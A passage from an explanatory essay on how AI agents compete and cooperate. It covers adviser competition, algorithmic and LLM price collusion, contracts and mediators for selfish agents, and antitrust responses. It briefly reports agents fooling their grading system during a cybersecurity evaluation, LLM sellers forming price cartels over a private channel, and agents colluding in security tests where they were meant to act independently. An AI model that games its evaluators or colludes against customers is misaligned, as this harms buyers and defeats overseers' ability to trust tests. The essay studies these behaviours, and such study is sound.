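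In the neutral version, accuracy seemed to rise even without selection, perhaps because Claude tends to add advice about careful work when it rewords instructions. The change was not statistically significant. *Evolving Deception* has no similar control, so some of the change in its agents may come from the rewriting itself rather than from the effort to win.

The market experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can make agents worse even when nobody intends it. But the same model and copying process also produced agents that were right 94% of the time. The difference was that buyers in the market with the worse agents paid in full for wrong answers, which real buyers would stop doing if they checked. The agents never dealt with each other, so the experiment shows how selection can harm customers but not how it affects conflict between agents.

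Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 exchange in which the philosopher Maarten Boudry called evolvable AI "domesticated, not feral". People do choose which agents to copy, and they can select for gentleness. But dog breeders serve owners, and a good guard dog may be a nuisance to the neighbours. Similarly, selection by principals favours agents that serve them faithfully, and if the principals are selfish, those agents defect in the example dilemma.

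### When competition serves the user

Competition between badly aligned agents can also protect the person who uses them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AI advisers before making a decision. None of the advisers has to share the user's goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's own. If *U*ᵢ is the utility of adviser *i* and *u* is the user's, there must be weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

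|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the advisers' utilities.

In one of the paper's examples, a doctor consults advisers built by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each adviser's utility is the benefit to the patient, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its own company's drug. The average of the two utilities is then the benefit to the patient plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The biases cancel out, so ε is 0.

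If the doctor can also recommend exercise, the average includes a bonus of 0.1 for either drug but none for exercise, and the best choice of *c* leaves an ε of 0.05. With ten companies and ten drugs, the bonus would be only 0.02, and ε would fall to 0.01. Adding companies would not reduce a bias they all share. If every company gained 0.2 from any prescription, ε would be 0.1 however many companies the doctor consulted.

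Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user's expected utility is at most 2ε lower than it would be with a single perfectly aligned adviser. To see why, suppose ε is 0 and the user did worse than this. The user would then do better if any adviser switched to what an aligned adviser would say. The weighted average of the advisers' utilities would rise too, so at least one adviser would gain by switching, which is impossible in an equilibrium. This argument assumes that the outcome is the same whichever adviser switches, which is true if an aligned adviser could always tell the user which action is best.

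The theorem assumes that all the advisers have the same information and commit in advance to how they will talk, and that the user knows this and responds perfectly. It considers only advisers that change their behaviour one at a time, so it does not rule out advisers agreeing to mislead the user together. The further condition is unnecessary in another version, where the user tests every adviser and then relies only on the one that leads to the best decisions.

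That version is close to how a company might choose a model, but the result is the opposite of El and Zou's. The doctor selects advisers by how well the patients do, while El and Zou's simulated shoppers selected pitches by how persuasive they were. Competition for the doctor's business therefore rewards good advice, provided she can measure it.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether their main condition is realistic. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then to judge them again under up to 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best weighted average of the reworded versions matched the original judgements much better than any single version did. This suggests that random errors in alignment can cancel out, but rewordings of one prompt are unlikely to share a commercial bias the way products from competing companies might.

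Even if the theorem applies, its guarantee covers only the user. Two diners who could each choose among competing assistants might both be served very well by them, and the assistants would still book every table in town.

### Selection that also rewards good conduct

Brennan and colleagues consider an environment that sometimes rewards agents for following rules. In their example, every copy of an agent faces the same choice between completing a task and following a rule. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. Only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce.

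A single copy has the best chance of being rewarded if it always completes the task. But if all the copies do this, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards observing the rule instead, which happens after five generations on average. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% observe the rule, although each copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time. In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, agents that always complete the task displace all others, but they die out once they are deployed where conduct also matters.

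The paper relates this to an incident in the summer of 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding or fooling their grading system. Brennan and colleagues caution that this does not show how the agents acquired the behaviour.

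Mixed behaviour has an advantage because all copies share the same risk. If customers judged each copy separately, always completing the task would again spread fastest, because some copies would be rewarded in every generation. A regulator that withdraws a whole model after one scandal creates a shared risk, while customers who each dismiss their own agent do not. Even the best mixture breaks the rule 80% of the time, because that is what the environment rewards. Rule-breaking disappears only in situations where people never reward it. Brennan and colleagues point out that an environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as good conduct, depending on how well it is designed.

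Later training can also undo what an agent has learned. Suppose an agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule in proportion to how often each has been rewarded, and people have rewarded completing the task in 20 of 100 cases and following the rule in the other 80. If the agent then trains where only completing the task is rewarded, it will break the rule in a third of cases after 20 more rounds and in half after 60. With ten times as much experience of people, it would take 600 rounds to reach half. An agent that forgets old experience would change sooner. Later training would not weaken a built-in prohibition, but experience could not correct the prohibition if it were mistaken.

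## When is cooperation among competing agents itself harmful?

Competition among selling agents protects buyers only while the agents keep competing. Suppose three agents, each working for a different company, sell the same bottled drink. A bottle costs each company $1.50. Every day, 300 people would pay up to $2.50 for one, and another 100 would pay up to $2. Customers go to the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them equally.

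If all three charge $2.50, each sells 100 bottles and makes $100 a day. If one drops its price to $2.49, it sells all 300 bottles and makes $297, while the others make nothing. The others then have a reason to go lower still, and the price falls until it is close to $1.50 and nobody makes a profit. For the sellers this is a social dilemma, in which holding the price is cooperation and undercutting is defection, but buyers are better off when the sellers defect because they pay less.

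| Price | Sellers' profit per day | Buyers' gain per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| $1.50 | $0 | $350 | $350 |

A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price. Ending the price war brings the sellers $300 and costs the buyers $350. The other $50 is lost because the 100 people who would pay no more than $2 now go without a drink. The price war is a conflict in the sense used here if only the sellers count, but not if the buyers count too, because then no other price would be better for everybody.

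Concern for others does not help unless it extends to the buyers. An agent that values its two rivals' profits as much as its own but ignores the customers will keep the price at $2.50, because undercutting would lower the sellers' total from $300 to $297. A benevolent agent would charge $2 or less. Claude agents ended their fight over a program with a truce, and the same skill would let rival sellers end a price war at their customers' expense.

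### How many sellers can hold a high price

Suppose *n* equal sellers set prices every day, and each weights the next day's profit by *w*. Each charges the high price as long as everyone else has done so. If anyone undercuts, they all sell at cost from then on. At the high price, the sellers share a total daily profit of 1.

A seller that holds the price gets 1/*n* every day, which is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *w*) in total. A seller that undercuts gets almost 1 on the first day and nothing afterwards. Holding the price is therefore at least as good when

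*w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

| Number of sellers | Weight on the next day needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.875 |

A high price is harder to hold with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the profit and would gain more by taking all of it for a day. But the threshold hardly matters where prices change often. A company that discounts the future by 5% a year and sets prices daily has a *w* of about 0.99987, and by this formula about 7,500 such companies could together hold a high price.

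The formula holds only if everyone notices a price cut at once, and delays make a high price harder to sustain. If nobody notices for *k* days, the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With a delay of a week, three sellers need a *w* of about 0.94 instead of 0.67. Selling at cost is also an equilibrium for any *w*, so the formula shows when a high price can last, but not whether agents will reach one.

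### Learners that punished undercutting

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that programs can collude. It tested programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation and corrects one entry at a time. Two sellers of slightly different products each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period's prices. They could not exchange messages, and nobody had instructed them to keep prices high.

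Profits are on a scale where 0% is the profit in the equilibrium of a single round and 100% is the profit if one owner controlled all the sellers. Two sellers reached 85% on average, three 64% and four 56%.

The programs might have set high prices only because they had learned badly. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained sellers to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this punishment made the original price cut unprofitable. The extra profit also largely disappeared when the sellers had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits. The sellers had therefore learned to reward and punish each other, as in the repeated example dilemma.

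Critics doubt that the programs would collude in a real market. With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is around eight years if prices change every five minutes. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* (2026) that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a company's objective. They also object that the competitors are committed to using the same algorithm.

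Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this, noting that profits began to rise long before learning was complete and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. But even trained programs need time to learn to collude with a new partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level.

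Other learning methods may not collude at all. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven standard methods, not including Q-learning, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer (*How language model agents reshape price competition*). After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 possible pairings were near the competitive price. The type of market probably doesn't explain the contrast with Q-learning, since Calvano and colleagues' programs kept at least 77% of the possible extra profit even when their products were identical.

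### Language models that need no practice

A language model can set prices without first spending years learning a market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in nearly the same simulated market. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 periods and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a program.

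The agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above. One version ended by warning the agent not to undermine profitability, while another ended by pointing out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The first version led to clearly higher prices, with total profits close to those of a monopoly. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold for the much newer GPT-5.2.

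The agents' notes suggested that they feared price wars. To test whether this fear affected their prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The fear therefore contributes to the high prices, but these effects are too small to explain them fully.

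Actual punishment was mild. With the wording that led to higher prices, an agent lowered its next price by about 10 cents on average for each dollar its competitor's price had fallen. This fits a system of rewards and punishments, but it doesn't show that an undercutter would have lost money. Calvano and colleagues had shown that for their programs.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment more cheaply with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found less collusion. The wording had the same kind of effect, but only 76% of runs ended above the competitive price with the warning about profitability, and only 29% did with the sentence about selling more.

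### When the sellers differ

In most of these experiments, the competitors were copies of the same program with the same instructions. Real companies buy different software and have different aims. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied these factors one at a time, using an open model based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
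|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about the present | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less access to the other's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | 8% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price early on, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

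Five patient agents failed to settle on a high price in any run. In the standard game, five sellers need a *w* of only 0.8 to sustain a high price, and these agents' instructions corresponded to a *w* of 0.95. The obstacle was therefore probably uncertainty about what the other four would do, rather than the temptation to undercut. Keppo and colleagues interpret the agents' written reasoning the same way. Letting the agents exchange messages could remove that obstacle.

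Differences between sellers lowered prices less with another model, GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive level, and prices were still 42% above it when one agent had less access to the other's past prices.

Bichler and colleagues found that the way a company connects a language model to its shop can matter as much as the model. Agents that saw a full record, including their rivals' prices, and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and, every 25 periods, chose how often to charge each of a range of prices. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

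Some evidence from real markets supports the idea that collusion needs similar sellers. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing software raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it, although the study concerns an older kind of software. If collusion does need similar sellers, the protection that differences between sellers provide could disappear as one kind of agent becomes standard.

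### Sellers with a private channel

In a pricing game described in its August 2026 report, Anthropic tested what happens when such sellers can talk. The game had three to eight agents, all with the same wholesale price and each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

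Sellers can sometimes collude more effectively by dividing up a market than by setting a common price, because sellers that serve different customers have no reason to undercut each other. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models divided up the market in a simulation where they chose how much of each of several products to supply.

The agents' agreements were cheap talk, since nothing bound them. In a single round, a seller still gains by undercutting an agreed minimum price, just as a player in the example dilemma still gains by defecting after a promise to cooperate. But if the game goes on and *w* is high enough (0.67 for three sellers, 0.875 for eight), a high price is one of many equilibria, and sellers can use messages to settle on which one to aim for, as hunters can in a stag hunt.

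When Anthropic also removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because three sellers of the same drink that compete as hard as possible will also all charge the same price, just above $1.50. A better test is how far the price was above cost, but Anthropic reports neither the price levels nor the number of runs. The experiment shows that agents with a private channel will form a cartel without being asked, but not how much the cartel would cost their customers.

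### Teaching agents when to compete

Collusion also happens outside markets. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes security tests in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated with one another when they were supposed to work independently. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important cause, because it taught them to defer to other agents.

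This makes it hard to choose a training method. The Foundation warns that strong deference to a group's goals makes large-scale collusion more likely, and considers it important to find out how readily agents will abandon their own task for one a group assigns. But agents that train against rivals may learn to exploit others, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the vending simulation.

The same conduct can be good in one setting and harmful in another, so teaching agents to be generally more cooperative or more competitive would not solve the problem. For example, an agent that never breaks its word is a better business partner but also a more reliable member of a cartel. When Claude Opus 5 broke agreements to keep prices up, its customers benefited. An honest agent therefore also has to refuse to make certain promises, and to know which ones, it has to consider people outside the deal. Three drink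 sellers who order from the wholesaler together may save money and pass some of it on to buyers, but an agreement among them on a minimum price can only hurt buyers.

Language models can apply such a distinction, at least when told to. Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents that had charged 57% above the competitive level then charged 29% below it, close to cost, so they gave up profit they could have earned without colluding. In Garra's experiment, a warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not all the way to the competitive level.

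The seller writes the instructions and gains from high prices. Keppo and colleagues point out that companies may have no reason to add such a line and that regulators could hardly check whether they had. A developer could train the same restraint into a model for all its customers, but sellers might then prefer a competing model that earns them more.

Measures that don't depend on the seller's goodwill worked better in Garra's experiment. Charging the agents the damages they could expect to pay if caught brought prices close to the competitive level, even with the wording that had raised prices most. Adding another active seller lowered prices further.

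Damages can deter the drink sellers, who overcharge their customers by $300 a day. If they have to repay three times the overcharge whenever they are caught, the expected cost is $900 a day times the chance of getting caught, so the cartel loses money if that chance is above one third. Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which damages of this kind lower the price that a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine does not. A fixed fine doesn't grow with the overcharge, so sellers who have decided to risk it have no reason to charge less.

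### What the law asks about pricing software

Damages require someone to establish that the sellers broke the law. According to Calvano and colleagues, competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements between competitors. It is more lenient towards tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement, partly because people find this very hard to do. Their programs colluded this way without leaving any trace of an agreement. In Anthropic's experiment, the messages about minimum prices look like the evidence investigators normally search for, but agents that only watched a public price list would leave no such evidence.

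No one has to intend the result, either. Fish and colleagues imagine merchants who ask their model whether it would collude. The researchers put this question to GPT-4, and its answer was no. Several merchants could each rely on that answer in good faith and still end up with high prices.

American officials have signalled that ignorance will not be much of a defence. Fish and colleagues quote a 2026 speech by Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, who said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He also said that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. The speech shows what officials expect of companies but doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

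Authorities can also restrict the information that pricing software uses. Keppo and colleagues say the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targets the use of competitors' nonpublic data. In their experiments, prices fell when one seller had less access to the other's past prices, which gives this approach some support. But restricting nonpublic data would not stop agents from colluding by watching public prices.

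Competition law may discourage the openness that helps agents cooperate for good purposes. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the example dilemma, but competing sellers could use the same method to enforce a cartel. Fish and colleagues mention a law firm that advises companies not to publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret this as communication with competitors.

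Investigators could test pricing software in ways they could not test a human manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a company's pricing program and run it in a simulated copy of the market, for instance by forcing a price cut and watching the response. For language models, Bichler and colleagues warn that examining the model and its instructions would not be enough. Investigators would also have to reproduce the information the agent receives and how often it sets a price.

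## Which rules make cooperation pay for selfish agents?

Tewolde and colleagues see a weakness in attempts to make language models more cooperative through prompts or further training, because both depend on users or developers who want a cooperative agent. A company can delete the instruction that tells its pricing agent not to collude, and a principal who loses money with a benevolent agent can switch to a selfish one. The alternative is to change the game rather than the agents, so that an agent that pursues only its own points does best by cooperating.

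Such a change is called a cooperation mechanism. As Tewolde and colleagues use the term, it leaves every player all its original actions and adds no payoff from outside. Cheap talk doesn't qualify, because defection remains dominant in the example dilemma whatever the players say. Having one player commit to a move first, or an outsider recommend moves to both, fails for the same reason.

### A contract and a mediator

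Suppose Row and Column can sign a contract under which a player who defects alone pays the other an amount *t*. If both sign, they face these payoffs.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | *t*, 3 − *t* |
| **Row defects** | 3 − *t*, *t* | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Any payment *t* above 1 makes cooperation better in both cases, and therefore strictly dominant. Both players then cooperate, so neither pays. Each gets 2 under the contract and 1 without it, so both have a reason to sign.

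The contract also changes which agents spread. When agents meet at random, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators if there is no contract, but cooperators earn *t* − 1 more than defectors if the contract is in force. Neither difference depends on the share of cooperators in the population. If *t* is 1.5, cooperators grow from 10% of the population to half in about 4.4 units of time under the contract.

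Both players have to consent to the payments. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player promises unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

A mediator needs no payments. It is a third party that offers to choose a player's move and publishes in advance what it will do. In the example dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player can now cooperate, defect, or delegate.

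| | Column delegates | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row never gets less by delegating to the mediator than by acting alone, and gets more if Column delegates too. Two selfish players can therefore both delegate and get 2 each. The mediator has no power over players who act alone, but players who delegate have to trust it to follow its published plan.

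### Six models and four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts and mediators with two older mechanisms, repetition and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, only one of which reasoned before answering. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The researchers told each model to maximise its own total points and had it play with every combination of the models, including copies of itself.

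The four games included the example dilemma and the trust game that Liu and colleagues used, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In another, a public goods game, three players each decided whether to put 1 point into a pot that was then multiplied by 1.5.

The remaining game was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Two players who both say 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by saying 4 instead. If each expects the other to say 4, each does better by saying 3, and the same reasoning then leads both to say 2.

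With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again, well above the 50% that cooperation requires in the example dilemma. They also saw their last three rounds. With reputation, each player met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. In a fuller version, the player also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners, of those partners' partners, and so on.

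Each model designed a mediator or a contract. The players voted on the proposals and then played under the winning one. They could still refuse to delegate to a mediator, and a contract took effect only if all of them accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. Whenever every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and the fuller version of reputation, this requires that play continue with high enough probability. The new equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means that the players would want to carry out its threats if the occasion arose.

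The proof uses strategies like grim trigger in each case. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome until someone deviates, and then everyone returns to the original equilibrium.

### How much of the gain the models achieved

The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The shares for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

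| Mechanism | Example dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% |

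The models and their instructions were the same in every row, so the rules alone raised the average from 7% to as much as 80%. The models' written reasoning is also consistent with self-interest. Under every mechanism, they most often justified their choices by their own payoff or by what a rational opponent would do, and rarely by concern for fairness.

The theorem applies equally to all the mechanisms, so it does not predict these differences. Repetition did well in the trust game but poorly in the public goods game, probably because a player in a group of three cannot withhold its contribution from a free-rider without also hurting the player who contributed. A contract can penalize only the free-rider.

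Mediation did worse than contracts partly because the weaker models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o achieved only 24% of the possible gain under mediation, compared with 86% for Claude. Tewolde and colleagues found cases where GPT-4o correctly identified delegating as the best choice but still chose partly at random to stay unpredictable.

The models were fairly good at writing rules. Their contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% in the example dilemma. In the trust game, most models managed this only 50% to 67% of the time. But a group needs only one good contract, and in most games at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

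Contracts may be too complicated for a simple problem. The study also included a stag hunt, where the players only need to trust each other. The average payoff was 3.7 without any mechanism and 4.3 with contracts, but 4.8 with repetition and between 4.9 and 5.0 with reputation. Under contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to reach the better outcome.

### When the better-earning models spread

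Tewolde and colleagues then used the payoffs from the experiment to simulate users gradually moving to whichever models earned most. They started with equal shares of the six models and applied replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain at the start | Share after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

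Without a mechanism, selection removed the little cooperation there was. GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly, became less common as models that exploited it spread. With a mechanism, selection favored models that sustained cooperation because they received higher payoffs.

A model's early success did not always last, because an agent that relies on generous partners does badly once they are gone. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen went from the second-highest payoff at the start to the second-lowest at the end.

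These results depend on a fixed set of six models. In a real market, a developer could train a new agent specifically to find loopholes in contracts or to break off a repeated game at the best moment. Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future research. They also could not run the simulation for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on the whole population, not just its current partner.

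### Why reputation did so poorly

In theory, reputation should have worked. The weight on the next round was 0.8 and partners always saw the record, so the setup comfortably met the condition Geng and colleagues derived for the example dilemma.

In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before there was any record to consult, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode or undercut between 50% and 100% of the time. These defections gave them bad reputations. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected against it 80% to 100% of the time, which damaged their own reputations too.

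A record of defections is also hard to interpret. Suppose Anna's agent defects against Ben's agent because Ben's agent has cheated others. Carl's agent sees only that Anna's agent defected, so it defects against Anna's agent. An agent then loses its good reputation by punishing a cheat. The fuller record should solve this problem, because it shows Carl's agent what Ben's agent had done. The proof for reputation relies on such information, since under its strategy, defecting against a partner in bad standing never harms an agent's own standing.

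Yet the models cooperated less when they had the fuller record, so missing information can't be the main explanation. They seem to have had trouble using the record. Tewolde and colleagues found that uncertainty about other players' intentions appeared in the reasons for 58% of the models' decisions under reputation, and reciprocity appeared in none. In the example dilemma, shorter records tended to increase cooperation. So did a lower chance of another round, although that should make a good reputation less valuable.

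The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. An agent in such a population gains little by building a good reputation and could do better by returning under a new identity.

People may find reputation easier. Tewolde and colleagues mention an experiment in which people gave more when help passed from person to person than when they dealt directly with the same partner. The comparison is imperfect because those people were passing on help they had received, not judging a stranger's record.

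### Contracts between reinforcement learners

Language models can read a contract, but a reinforcement learner has to learn by trial and error how each contract affects its reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) trained selfish learners in groups of two, four and eight. One agent proposed a contract, which took effect only if all the others accepted it. Otherwise, they played the original game.

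In Cleanup, the contract paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed, and the others shared the cost. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple from a nearly bare patch had to compensate the others. The researchers wrote these terms, and the agents chose only the amount.

Another game shows why payments can be necessary. An ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. The penalty for each moment of delay is 100 for the ambulance and only 1 for a car. Letting the ambulance through still delays the cars, so selfish drivers would never sign a contract that only obliged them to wait. The ambulance can get them to sign by paying each car according to how far behind the ambulance it stays.

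In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of every size with contracts earned the largest possible total reward. Learners without contracts mostly defected, and so did learners that could only give each other part of their reward. A selfish player has no reason to give reward away after everyone has moved, so the option to give does not change the equilibrium. Contracts work because players commit to transferring reward before they move.

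Standard training was less reliable in the harder games. Early in training, the agents responded badly even to good contracts, so the proposer could learn to avoid those contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then froze their play and let them learn which contracts to propose and accept. In Cleanup, Harvest and the ambulance game, the agents then did at least as well as a single program trained to control them all. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had enough room to stay out of each other's way. The single program was an imperfect benchmark, because the number of joint moves it had to consider grew exponentially with the number of agents.

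### Incentives learned from good outcomes

To write a contract, someone has to know which actions cause the trouble. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) instead inferred incentives from examples of how whole groups fared. Two agents shared a tree with 16 apples, and the researchers subjected the game to different disruptions. They scored each run on how well the group held up and recovered, using each agent's consumption, the number of apples left, inequality, and how long the agents went without food.

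The overall score was the harmonic mean of the scores on each measure, which penalises a bad result on any one of them. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. So a group could not make up for an empty tree or a starving member by doing well on everything else.

The program then looked for a reward function that gave better runs a higher total. In one version, if *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards that a candidate function gives to two runs, it predicts that the first is better with probability

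e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

and the program adjusts the function until these predictions match the ranking as closely as possible. New agents then trained on the result. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues report that a mixture of each agent's own reward and the learned group reward sustained cooperation and reduced the number of times the tree ran out.

This method suits a single owner who controls all the agents, such as a company with a fleet of robots. If rival companies own the agents, it has the same weakness as Altmann and colleagues' reward exchange, because a selfish company has a reason to train its agent only on the reward from apples.

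### Bad equilibria and unequal shares

A mechanism makes cooperation possible for selfish agents but does not guarantee it. If Row and Column each expect the other to reject the contract, neither gains by accepting, because the contract takes effect only if both sign. If both ignore the mediator and defect, neither gains by being the only one to delegate. Tewolde and colleagues point out that everyone defecting remains an equilibrium under all their mechanisms.

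Christoffersen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem. If one agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. But this seems to require each agent to vote as if its own vote decided the outcome, because an agent that is sure another will reject the contract loses nothing by rejecting it too.

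In their model, the proposer also keeps the entire gain. Suppose Row proposes the contract with a *t* of 1.5 but asks Column for a signing fee of 1. Both then cooperate, leaving Row with 3 and Column with 1. Column would have got 1 without the contract, so it has no selfish reason to refuse. A designer could limit the payments to prevent this, but the agents might then be unable to agree on the contract that produces the largest total payoff. Letting several agents make proposals can also lower the total, because an agent may use one contract to strengthen its position before the next.

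Gains were unequal among the language models too. The non-reasoning version of Gemini achieved 114% of the possible gain under contracts, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o achieved 45%. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed, though its score varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

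Payments also have to be possible. An agent cannot compensate someone for an heirloom if no amount of money would replace it. And people outside the agreement may object to cooperation within it, as buyers would if rival sellers let a mediator set their prices.

### Somebody has to enforce the rules

In Christoffersen and colleagues' experiments, the program changed the agents' rewards automatically, so no agent could break a contract. When companies sign a contract, someone has to establish who defected and collect the payment.

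The contract must set a larger payment if the court or platform enforcing it makes mistakes. If each player's action is misjudged with probability *e*, defecting raises a player's expected payment by *t*(1 − 2*e*) instead of *t*, so cooperation is dominant only if *t*(1 − 2*e*) is above 1. If *e* is 10%, *t* must be above 1.25. The required payment grows without limit as *e* approaches one half, because the verdict then depends less and less on what the player did.

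Enforcement is easier when the result shows who caused it. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if each agent's departure from the plan leaves a distinct trace, a much simpler set of contracts is enough, because nobody has to watch every action. A platform could count the pieces of waste each agent removed, but it would have more trouble telling whether a negotiating agent had lied or made an honest mistake.

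### What no rule can achieve

The players in all these games knew one another's payoffs. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that private information can make full efficiency impossible under any rules. They considered a seller with one item and a possible buyer, each knowing only their own value for the item. An efficient rule transfers the item whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

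Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an item are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000, and an agent bargains for each side. The seller's agent gains by slightly overstating the seller's value, because the seller gets a better price if the sale still goes through and loses only sales that were barely worth making. The buyer's agent gains by understating the buyer's value for the same reason.

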